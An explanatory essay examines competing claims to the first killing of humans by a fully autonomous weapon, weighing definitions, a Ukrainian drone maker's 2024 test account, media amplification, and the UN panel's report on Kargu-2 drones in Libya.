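# Competing claims to the first killing of humans by a fully autonomous weapon

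## What would count as a first killing by a fully autonomous weapon

A fully autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, that ten small drones of this kind had killed Russian soldiers in a front-line test in 2024. Its headline, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reprinted, was *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Tom's Hardware also wrote of the "first autonomous killings of humans" in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

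The claim has rivals:

- Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya: spring 2020; public through a UN panel's report of 8 March 2021, which the press took up around the end of that May.
- A Russian drone that killed three civilians: July 2026, so the news of it also came after Kokhanovskyy's account.
- The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives on radars, in use since the early 1990s, and land mines, which are older still: public knowledge for decades.

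The Libyan dates come from documents that Rešlová collected in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Which of these cases came first depends partly on the evidence, but also on what "selects" means and what else people take "autonomous" to require.

### Who does what in an attack

In an attack, a person or machine must find an object, identify it, choose it as a target, approach it and strike it. Militaries call this sequence a kill chain and divide it in various ways, but these five steps are enough to distinguish between the weapons discussed here.

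With an ordinary piloted drone, people handle all five. The pilot flies by live video from the drone's camera and usually works with a crew. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the crew for one such strike in Ukraine at three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. This control depends on a radio link, which jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can break. The drone then falls or drifts off course.

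Last-mile guidance is software that steers a drone through its final approach to a target a person has already chosen. For example, the pilot finds a truck, decides to hit it and marks it on the screen. The software then keeps the truck in view and flies the drone into it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) gives early versions of the American Switchblade 600 as an example. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, an expendable flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Operators of those early versions gave up control only for the dive.

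A fully autonomous drone needs people only to choose the area, load a description of what to attack, and launch it. The drone then finds and attacks targets itself. Recent designs mostly do this with machine vision, which is software that recognises objects in camera images, usually after training on many examples.

| Step | Piloted drone | Drone with last-mile guidance | Fully autonomous drone |
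| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Pilot searches by camera | Pilot searches by camera | Software searches an area set before launch |
| Identify | Pilot judges what the object is | Pilot judges what the object is | Software matches the object to a stored pattern |
| Choose | Pilot or commander decides | Pilot or commander decides, pilot marks the target | Software decides |
| Approach | Pilot steers | Software steers | Software steers |
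| Strike | Pilot completes the attack | Software completes the attack | Software completes the attack |

The "choose" row is the one that matters, because a drone with last-mile guidance and a fully autonomous drone can spend their last half-minute in exactly the same way, with no radio link and software at the controls. So a report that a drone had no contact with its operator when it killed someone doesn't establish whether software chose the target. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws roughly the same line. It groups drones whose software only locks onto a target and tracks it through the camera with heat-seeking missiles, which it does not regard as truly autonomous even though no human supervises their flight.

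People debating these weapons often classify them by the human's role in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each target before the weapon attacks it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can stop it. Last-mile guidance keeps a human in the loop because a person approves the target before the software takes over. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the human was out of the loop in the Ukrainian test. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all."

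### The definitions on offer

Academics and campaigners use the phrase "human in the loop", but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the Pentagon last revised its rules, noted that the phrase had never appeared in US Defense Department policy. The department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop 2023). "Engage" here means attack. The Pentagon has used nearly the same definition since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version dropped the word "human" before "operator", which changes little because the new directive defines an operator as a person.

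This definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the Pentagon calls operator-supervised and expressly lists as autonomous. A weapon that can attack without human action qualifies even if an operator can override it. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, describes the Pentagon's categories as based on the operator's role in targeting, not on the weapon's technological sophistication. Even a land mine would meet the definition as worded, and it is excluded only by a separate clause under which the directive does not apply to mines.

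Read literally, the word "can" in the Pentagon's definition means that a weapon qualifies if it is able to attack by itself, even when a person approves every shot. Just Security reads the definition more narrowly, as covering weapons both able and authorised to attack by themselves. The Pentagon may well apply it that way, but the definition doesn't state that condition. The difference is minor when classifying hardware but large when deciding whether a particular death was an autonomous killing, because that depends on what the weapon did that day.

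In the Pentagon's scheme, semi-autonomous weapons attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has picked. This roughly matches a human in the loop, except that the operator may approve a group instead of a single object, and the directive is vague about how large a group can be. The Pentagon's examples are a particular formation of tanks, a particular flight of aircraft or a particular flotilla. Just Security describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it twenty minutes later. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive doesn't make clear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose. Just Security suggests that the repeated "particular" excludes categories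 as wide as "any hostile soldier". If so, the Ukrainian test counts as autonomous, since Kokhanovskyy says his drones were to kill everything they found in an area.

In a statement to UN experts on 3 August 2021, which Rešlová reprints, the ICRC described an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon attacks when something in its surroundings matches a "target profile", a pattern of sensor readings such as a certain kind of radar signal, the image of a truck or, for a mine, the pressure of a foot. The ICRC calls this profile a "generalized approximation of a type of target". Its main concern is that the user therefore chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the attack.

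The ICRC and the Pentagon would classify most weapons the same way, but they would differ on a weapon sent against a group of targets, such as "that formation of tanks." The Pentagon can call it semi-autonomous because an operator selected the group. The ICRC would have reason to call it autonomous because nobody chose which tank it hit or when. A similar case occurred in June 2025, when Ukrainian quadcopters (four-rotor drones) attacked airfields deep inside Russia in an operation named Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could carry on after losing the signal and rank targets with their own machine vision.

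Others set a much higher standard. The UNIDIR commentary lists features that observers generally associate with "true lethal autonomy", such as setting priorities among objectives, adapting complex tactics on the move, or making decisions based on the legal principles of armed conflict. By that standard, the first autonomous killing has probably not happened yet. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but a few pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" means that a drone receives a goal and works out its own route, navigation, target and method, while "fully autonomous" means only that it selects and attacks targets. CSIS would also like the Pentagon to extend its definition to the software that commands weapons and assigns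 them targets. A search for the first killing would then have to include command programs as well as drones.

The Congressional Research Service reports that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the subject in 2013, and a group of governmental experts has worked on it since 2016. The group was still discussing draft text in 2025, and the definition was among the open issues, according to Just Security.

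The American wording may change too. On 5 June, five days before the New Scientist report, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted in early September that the deadline was near. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, which leaves the 2023 text in place.

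### One drone, several answers

Suppose an army launches a drone over a wood to attack trucks. The drone recognises a truck by a rule that an engineer wrote by hand: a warm object within a certain range of lengths and widths. A soldier watches the video and can call the drone back by pressing a button, but does not press it. The drone dives on a truck and kills the driver.

This hypothetical drone is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. It is also autonomous under the ICRC's, because a target profile triggered the attack. But many people understand "autonomous weapon" more narrowly, and each narrower definition changes whether the drone qualifies.

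Some would require machine learning, meaning that the software derived its recognition rule from examples instead of getting it from an engineer. This would exclude the invented drone, mines and the Harpy. Zak Kallenborn, one of the first people to report on the Libyan case, made a decent argument for this requirement in a 2021 article in The Verge that Rešlová also reprints. Older loitering munitions typically respond to radar emissions, which a child walking down the street does not produce. Software that has learned to recognise soldiers in pictures might mistake the child for one. Machine learning therefore changes the mistakes a weapon can make, but in both cases a person launched the weapon without knowing whom it would hit.

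A requirement that the weapon be aimed at people also excludes the invented drone, which attacked a truck and killed the driver because he was inside. The drone would meet the requirement if its target profile described people on foot instead of trucks. The requirement also excludes the Harpy, but not an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but its definition of an autonomous weapon does not distinguish between people and objects as targets.

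If the weapon must be beyond recall, the drone does not qualify, because the soldier can call it off with a button. It would qualify if its radio were switched off before launch, even though its targeting software would be the same. Mines meet the requirement, and so does the Ukrainian test if Kokhanovskyy's account of it is right. The Pentagon's definition, by contrast, counts a weapon as autonomous whether or not an operator can override it.

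Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC includes any of these requirements in its definition. A definition with all of them would count only a killing by a weapon that learned to recognise its targets, that someone sent after people, and that nobody could call back. This would exclude both mines and the Harpy. It would also fit the Ukrainian test, as its maker describes it, almost suspiciously well, which is a reason to be careful about choosing the definition after hearing the claim. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, told The Verge that the line between autonomous and automated "has shifted over the decades". The Harpy's manufacturer still advertised it in 2021 as "an autonomous weapon for all weather".

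### Five tests for a claim

Once the definition is fixed, a claim to the first killing has to pass five tests:

1. Capability: the weapon could select and attack targets without further human action.
2. Mode: it was operating that way during the attack.
3. Death: someone died.
4. Cause: this weapon killed them.
5. Priority: no earlier case qualifies under the same definition.

Most of the confusion about "firsts" seems to come from treating strong evidence that a case meets one test as evidence that it also meets the next.

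A weapon's capability to attack autonomously is the easiest part to argue for, because manufacturers advertise it. UNIDIR warns that contractors' claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a bad actor's assurance that a person stays in the loop, and that even taking a weapon apart won't always show what it can do. Even proof of the capability wouldn't show which mode the weapon was in when it killed someone. The American company Anduril makes drones called Altius that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another under a single operator. Just Security says they could plausibly count as autonomous, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Pentagon's directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and UNIDIR observes that the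 two look alike to someone on the ground under such a weapon.

Proving that a drone was operating autonomously does not prove that it killed anyone. It may have crashed, found no target, or hit an empty truck. A live video link gives the operator's side a record of what the drone hit, but also leaves room for suspicion that the operator chose the target. Without a link, that suspicion is much weaker, but the record is usually much weaker too. To confirm a death, someone then has to visit the site, watch from another aircraft, or recover data from the wreck.

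Bodies at the site don't show what caused the deaths either, since drones are rarely the only weapons in use. McDonald made this point about Libya, where long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so any of several weapons could have caused a given casualty. Even if each step of a claim is likely, the whole claim may not be. If capability, mode, death and cause each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before them hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent.

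Whether a killing was the first is a different sort of test, because it depends on every earlier attack. Even a maker who knows everything about his own drones may not know what other makers' drones have done. The same criteria also have to apply to every case, so anyone who rules out mines because they contain no machine learning has to show that machine learning picked the target in the new case. The order in which events become public is a poor guide to the order in which they happened. Kokhanovskyy's test took two years to reach the press, and another army could be keeping an older one secret.

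## A drone maker's account of a Ukrainian test

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, gave his account of the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and New Scientist published it on 10 June 2026. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy games entrepreneur who now has a drone startup. Almost everything published about the test since then comes from what he told New Scientist.

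### What Kokhanovskyy described

By his account, Ukrainian soldiers took ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then entered what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched an area that people had set beforehand and attacked what it found. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, in a remark that Tom's Hardware reprinted. Afterwards, people flew ordinary piloted drones over the area to check the results and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

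He described the test as a one-off. AVBrief reports that his company has not repeated it, which leaves open whether anyone else has.

Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed", but the software must have had some target profile, because the camera would mostly have shown trees, mud and craters. The results suggest that the profile covered vehicles and perhaps people on foot. But "a couple of soldiers, one truck" would also fit a drone that recognised only the truck and killed two men inside it. Anyone who counts only weapons aimed at people would need to know which happened.

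### What he could know first-hand

Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology, so he is a good witness to what the software could do. But he was not there when the soldiers used it, and he must be relying on what members of the unit told him or showed him about the flight and what the piloted drones found. He did not name the unit.

It is also not entirely clear whose drones they were. AVBrief refers to "his aircraft", Tom's Hardware calls him "a drone maker and technology supplier", and Ars Technica published a correction about Aero Center after covering the story. The difference matters a little because a company that builds, programs and hands over a complete drone knows more about how it will behave than one that supplies a component for soldiers to fit to their own drone and configure themselves.

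The drones had no video link, so no recording of the attacks exists. The piloted drones that came afterwards must have had one, because their pilots steered by it. Footage of the aftermath may therefore have existed, but nobody has published any.

The deaths are therefore inferred. Someone saw soldiers and a truck on a screen, knew that ten drones had gone to the same area with orders to attack, and concluded that the drones were responsible. Nobody watched a drone dive on a soldier. The conclusion is sensible, and soldiers at the front draw similar ones every day, but the evidence is much weaker than most of the headlines suggest.

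### 2023 or 2024?

Two years before June 2026 is mid-2024. Tom's Hardware and AVBrief give the year as 2024, and *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako, puts the test "around mid-2024". These dates are probably not independent, since the writers could have got them by subtracting two years from 2026.

SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) adds that the test took place during a counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better than 2024. Russian forces took Bakhmut in May 2023. Ukraine began its large counteroffensive the next month, and by September its troops had retaken the villages of Klishchiivka and Andriivka, just south of the city. By mid-2024, Russian forces were attacking. In April they had reached the edge of Chasiv Yar, a few kilometres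 west of Bakhmut, and in early July Ukraine's army withdrew from the town's easternmost district. Ukraine's major offensive that year began in August, in Russia's Kursk region, far to the north.

The place names fit a test in either 2023 or 2024. The front ran between the two towns for much of the time from the fall of Bakhmut to the summer of 2024, so "near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar" describes the same few kilometres of ground in both years. Chasiv Yar became famous as a battlefield only in 2024, which slightly favours the later date, but in 2023 it lay just behind the Ukrainian lines and would have been a natural place to launch from.

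The test may have accompanied a small local counterattack in 2024, in which case "counteroffensive" exaggerated its size, or it may have taken place in the summer of 2023, in which case "two years ago" loosely meant nearly three. Both are plausible because he was recalling an event he did not attend. The exact year doesn't affect the comparison with Libya in 2020, but it does affect the comparison with other Ukrainian drones, because reports of drones picking their own targets in Ukraine were already appearing in 2023.

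### The five tests

Capability is the easiest test for the claim to pass, although some well-informed people seem at first to contradict the claim. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in early 2025, after the test had supposedly taken place, that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which was online by April 2026, draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts, and concludes that weapons able to navigate, detect, select and strike without a human pilot do not exist yet.

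But Bondar said that a drone with one chip for recognising targets and another for flying by itself could find a target and decide to strike it. The armed forces did not allow this, she said, because the software still made too many mistakes. In one case it classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", likewise told Euromaidan Press that both sides "already have this capability" but do not use it widely.

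The obstacle was mostly reliability. A weapon for everyday use has to find most of the targets in an area and avoid attacking its own side, and the software performed poorly at both. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed things that pilots could see, including tanks in a field. People are harder to spot than tanks, and another National Guard programmer explained that detection becomes much less reliable when the target fills only a few pixels of the image, as a soldier does when seen from a distance through a cheap camera.

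A one-off test requires far less of the drones. If three out of ten hit something and the rest find nothing, the weapon has still selected and attacked targets. The software also doesn't have to tell friend from foe if the unit sends the drones to a place where it expects to find only enemies. Smith argues that telling a soldier from a medic, or an army truck from a civilian one, is the hardest technical problem, but that it matters less on a depopulated stretch of front where a commander can assume that anyone moving is hostile. Kokhanovskyy says his drones did not attempt such distinctions. This makes his claim about their capability quite believable, and helps explain why nobody would want to use them routinely. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that such an attack takes careful planning and risks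 killing civilians or the army's own troops.

The drones may have been able to choose targets without doing so during the test. The evidence that they did is Kokhanovskyy's word, which presumably rests on what the unit told him. The published accounts differ on when the autonomous mode began and who started it. Tom's Hardware writes that the soldiers sent the drones off with the mode engaged. InternetUA writes that the soldiers had programmed the drones to fly to the front line and activate it there. Mako writes that the drones "cut their communications link", which implies that they had one at first.

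If a pilot flew a drone to the area by video, saw a truck and only then switched modes, a person arguably chose the target, and the case begins to look like last-mile guidance. That comparison fails if nobody saw the area on that flight. Kokhanovskyy's insistence that "you cannot see the video" suggests that nobody did, but he may have been talking only about the period after the switch. A log of what the drone transmitted might show whether anyone saw the area, but Mako notes that weapons that work with little or no data link may leave no such log.

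The piloted drones found "a couple of soldiers", whom InternetUA describes as dead. That is probably right, because drone pilots see many casualties on camera and get good at judging them. But motionless soldiers may be wounded, unconscious or pretending to be dead, and there is no report that anyone reached them. It is also unclear how long after the attack the piloted drones arrived.

The claim is weakest on what caused the deaths. The ground between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar was among the most heavily fought-over in the war, and artillery, mortars, mines and piloted drones killed people there throughout 2023 and 2024. Both armies often had to leave their dead behind, and wrecked vehicles stayed where they stopped, so a drone pilot searching a few square kilometres of that front on an ordinary day might well have found two bodies and a truck.

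Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the ten drones had a 50 per cent chance of killing someone. If they did, the inspection had an 80 per cent chance of finding a couple of soldiers and a truck. If they didn't, it had a 30 per cent chance of finding older casualties that looked much the same. Such a finding would raise the probability that the drones killed someone from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent. If the unit had also photographed the area just before the attack and seen no bodies or wrecks, the 30 per cent might drop to 5, and the same finding would raise the probability to about 94 per cent.

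The unit may well have done this. Soldiers would have good reason to look at an area before sending drones to destroy everything in it, and fresh damage from a small explosive charge can be distinctive. But nobody has said the unit did, so an outsider can't count it as support for the claim.

Kokhanovskyy may not have claimed that the test was a first. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* attributes that claim to "a senior figure in the Ukrainian defense industry", meaning him. But the remarks of his that other outlets reprinted only describe what the drones did, and the phrase "for the first time" is in New Scientist's headline. If the claim came from the magazine, he is not responsible for defending it. He would be poorly placed to do so anyway, since he has no special knowledge of what other armies did before 2024.

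### The army's response and an elusive rule

Ukraine's defence ministry has not commented on the test, and Mako writes that Kyiv is unlikely to confirm it. Major Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian officer, said that his regiment uses no such drones. InternetUA reports that an unnamed commander, apparently the same man, said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions, and that the military takes great care to avoid civilian casualties. None of this contradicts Kokhanovskyy, who did not say that the unit belonged to this regiment or that anyone still uses the drones.

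The silence is also weak evidence. It slightly favours Kokhanovskyy's account, because if the story were false, Ukraine could easily deny it, and a denial would suit its position at the United Nations, where it has supported resolutions on the human role in the use of force. But ministries at war routinely refuse to discuss reports of secret tests, true or false, and denying one story invites questions about the next.

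Officials have said more about their general policy. Danylo Tsvok runs the Defense AI Center A1, which the ministry set up in March 2026. In an interview that Newsday carried in late April, he said the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that he also said people will still make the final decision and that fully autonomous weapons are not among the country's projects. He was describing the ministry's work in 2026, so one unit could still have tried something else two or three years earlier.

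Several outlets also mention a Ukrainian rule against what Kokhanovskyy described, but they describe the rule differently. According to Mako, Ukraine "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception". Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages.

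Mako's version can't be right as worded, because the Ukrainian military openly uses AI in the final stage. Tsvok himself named last-mile guidance by machine vision as one area where AI already affects combat. In *Next-generation interceptors*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence advertises a system that automates 95 per cent of the process of shooting down Russian Shahed attack drones. An operator selects the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it and attacks it. So the rule, whatever its exact text, presumably requires a person to choose or confirm the target and leaves the flying to software, which means a drone in Terminator mode would break it.

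It is less clear whether the rule existed at the time of the test. The outlets that mention it describe current rules without giving a date or naming a document. Bondar told Nover in early 2025 that Ukraine had no legislation or regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper from the Ministry of Digital Transformation with no legal force. She said the armed forces kept humans in the loop because they did not trust the software, though no law required it. Even UNITED24 Media, a few paragraphs after describing the ministry's rules, writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. The rule may be an internal instruction that falls short of a policy, or it may be newer than Bondar's interview, in which case the test did not violate it.

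### Reasons to lie and reasons to believe him

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy would like the rules to change and describes his current project, a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only for the last step. If Ukraine stopped requiring a human for that step, he could sell a product that needs fewer people and can work without a radio link. He told foreign journalists at an embassy event about earlier drones that did the whole job by themselves, and that story is useful advertising for such a product. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the same event indicated that the government was already discussing looser rules with defence companies.

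On the other hand, the account gains some credibility, though not much, because the drone maker says he helped to do something that may have been forbidden. People don't usually invent such stories, which is why courts often give extra weight to statements that damage the speaker. But a rule against it may not have existed yet, as the previous paragraphs suggest. If it did, the soldiers who launched the drones would probably have more to fear from it than their supplier. He also spoke at an event hosted by his own country's embassy, with officials present, so he does not seem to have expected much trouble.

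The modesty of the story is better evidence in his favour. Someone inventing a success for marketing could have claimed that ten drones hit more than a couple of soldiers and a truck. If each hit took one drone, about seven of the ten had no effect that the inspection noticed. InternetUA notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots, and on these figures they may have done worse. Kokhanovskyy also said that his company never repeated the test, which would be an odd detail to invent if he were trying to sell drones.

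It seems more likely than not that a unit carried out some test of this kind, but it is much less certain that the drones killed the soldiers whom the pilots later saw. Kokhanovskyy could be honest and still be wrong about the deaths if he was repeating someone else's honest mistake.

### How one interview became many reports

Outlets in several countries covered the test within days. Ars Technica was careful, and InternetUA's article, which is based on the Ars Technica report, keeps the condition "if this is true". Others were less careful, especially in their headlines. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* has an unqualified headline, though its text begins with "may have killed". Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, on the Swiss site watson, states the killings as fact in both the headline and the summary. The least cautious wording is in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in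 Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

| Outlet | Headline | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom's Hardware | "marking first autonomous killings of humans" | "(perhaps) the first time in an actual battle" |
| OECD | "Cause Fatalities" | "the first confirmed instance" |
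| Small Wars Journal, June | "Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers" | The manufacturer "has confirmed" it, then "if true" |
| InternetUA | Drones "destroyed" Russian soldiers (translated) | "If this is true" (translated) |
| Glavnoe | "independently eliminated occupiers for the first time" | "may have killed" |
| Small Wars Journal, August | "Reportedly Kill" | "If confirmed" |

Tom's Hardware has the widest gap between headline and text. Its headline is about the first autonomous killings, but the article calls the interview "the most compelling evidence yet", which compares it with the evidence for earlier cases. The article later casts doubt on the headline by suggesting that Ukraine is probably not the first or only country to have let AI drones inflict casualties on enemy soldiers.

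The most misleading word was "confirmed", because to confirm a claim normally means to add support for it. Small Wars Journal wrote in June that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, when he was in fact the first to claim them publicly. The same article changed "a couple of soldiers" to "two Russian soldiers", a natural reading that makes the count sound firmer than it was. The OECD entry then used the phrase "first confirmed instance", which a search engine or a hurried researcher may present as the OECD's own finding.

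In his August article, Mako is properly cautious about whether the test took place, but he wrongly says that, if confirmed, it would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. Reports about the drones in Libya, accurate or not, had been public for five years by then.

These repeated reports add no new evidence. InternetUA's version, for instance, came from the unit through Kokhanovskyy, New Scientist, Ars Technica and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, in that order. New Scientist asked outside experts for comment, including MariaRosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, but they were reacting to the account and had no separate knowledge of the test.

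On 19 August, more than two months after the interview, UNITED24 Media wrote that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence. The outlet is Ukrainian and has government backing, so it was better placed than most to find a second source. No corroboration or denial appears to have come out since. The soldiers who launched the ten drones and the pilots who flew over the area afterwards would know far more than Kokhanovskyy, but none of them seems to have spoken publicly.

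## The UN panel's report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya

Three or four years before the test near Bakhmut, a Turkish quadcopter called the Kargu-2 may have picked out and attacked fighters retreating from Tripoli. The evidence is two paragraphs in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, which the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) sent to the Security Council. The six-member panel's job was to find out who was breaking the UN's arms embargo, travel bans, asset freezes and limits on oil exports. Many of the report's 548 pages are about cargo ships that switched off their tracking signals. The panel also looked into some attacks on civilians, but it wrote about weapons mainly to establish who had sent them to Libya.

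### The retreat from Tripoli

Khalifa Haftar, whose forces controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli in April 2019. The UN-recognised and Turkish-backed Government of National Accord held the city. According to the panel, the two sides had reached a stalemate by the end of the year. Haftar had more air power, and his Pantsir anti-aircraft missile vehicles easily shot down the government's few armed drones. Turkey then sent the government frigates, anti-aircraft missiles, howitzers, jamming equipment and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Fayez Serraj, announced an offensive. Government forces retook the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June.

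The panel placed the drone attacks during this retreat but gave no date. Most journalists chose March. An NPR story that WRVO (2021) carried refers to "a March 2020 skirmish". Olivier Dujardin, a French analyst, wrote in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* that, according to the UN, an autonomous drone had killed someone on 27 March. But 27 March is only the day Serraj announced the offensive, and the panel did not mention anyone killed by a Kargu-2.

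According to its list of embargo violations, the panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya on 27 May 2020. The drone may have arrived much earlier, because the panel sometimes learned of weapons long after they went into use. For example, it identified the transfer of T-122 Sakarya rocket launchers on 18 July, but wrote that they had supported the breakout from Tripoli, which was over by early June. The Independent reported that the Kargu-2 may have been operational since January 2020. So an attack could have happened in almost any week from late March to early June.

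### Paragraphs 63 and 64

In paragraph 63, the panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". The unmanned combat aircraft are large armed drones that people fly by remote control, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The panel gave the Kargu-2 as an example of the lethal autonomous weapons systems and added "other loitering munitions".

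Because of the word "or", this sentence would be true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack. Paragraph 64 is a little stronger, because there the panel used "and", writing that retreating units suffered "continual harassment" from both kinds of weapon. So the panel evidently believed that weapons it classed as autonomous took part. But neither paragraph gives a place, a target or a number of dead for any particular attack.

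The next sentence in paragraph 63 caused most of the excitement. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The panel was describing how the weapons were set up, and did not say that anyone saw them attack that way. A drone that doesn't require a link may still have one, which its operator may be using to choose targets. Even a drone with no link may only be using last-mile guidance, steering itself to a target that a person has already chosen.

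The panel summed up the programming as "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Soldiers call a missile "fire and forget" if it needs no help after launch, usually because the shooter has already chosen the target. "Find" adds that the weapon looks for a target by itself, which would make it fully autonomous. It is the only word that clearly goes beyond last-mile guidance, and it is weak evidence because it comes from a slogan that the panel put in quotation marks without naming a source.

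In the English original, the panel also called this a capability. In the French version that Dujardin quotes, the drones "étaient donc réellement en mode d'autoguidage automatique", meaning they really were in automatic homing mode. The French is firmer about how the drones were operating but weaker about whether they searched for targets, because it leaves out "find".

Some readers also took the phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 as evidence of deaths. In The Verge's article, which Rešlová reprints, it refers to Haftar's forces in general. In the panel's report, however, "These suffered significant casualties" directly follows a mention of the Pantsirs, and the same sentence describes their use "in a passive electro-optical role", meaning that they aimed by camera with the radar off to avoid jamming. That description fits an air-defence vehicle, not a retreating soldier. Steve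 Trimble read the sentence correctly in *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*. The panel was describing losses of equipment, though some Pantsir crews may well have died with their vehicles.

### What the panel had to go on

Trimble made a different mistake. He wrote that the panel had footnoted the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote belongs to the next sentence, about a Turkish jamming system called Koral. The sentences on the Kargu-2 have no footnote of their own. In a general footnote for the whole subsection, the panel listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, its own analysis, two think-tank publications and social media commentary. Any of these could be the source of the sentence about programming, so the claim may have come from several good sources or from someone who had read the manufacturer's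 website.

The panel referred readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic, for information on the drone. It used such infographics to give details and evidence of embargo violations, in this case Turkey's transfer of the drone to Libya. The panel called the Kargu-2 simply a loitering munition in the titles of the annex and the table entry.

The panel could be far more thorough when it investigated a killing. On 4 January 2020 an air strike on Tripoli's military academy killed about 30 cadets. The panel's annex on that attack includes a report by Libyan military engineers, who collected fragments at the site and identified a Chinese guided missile, the Blue Arrow 7. The annex also lists the service numbers of 26 of the dead. In its account of the deaths of 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June, at the end of the retreat from Tripoli, the panel wrote that its images weren't sharp enough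 to identify the explosives used. The passage on the Kargu-2 contains no such evidence or caveat. It appears in a subsection on how smuggled weapons changed the war, as part of the panel's account of a campaign.

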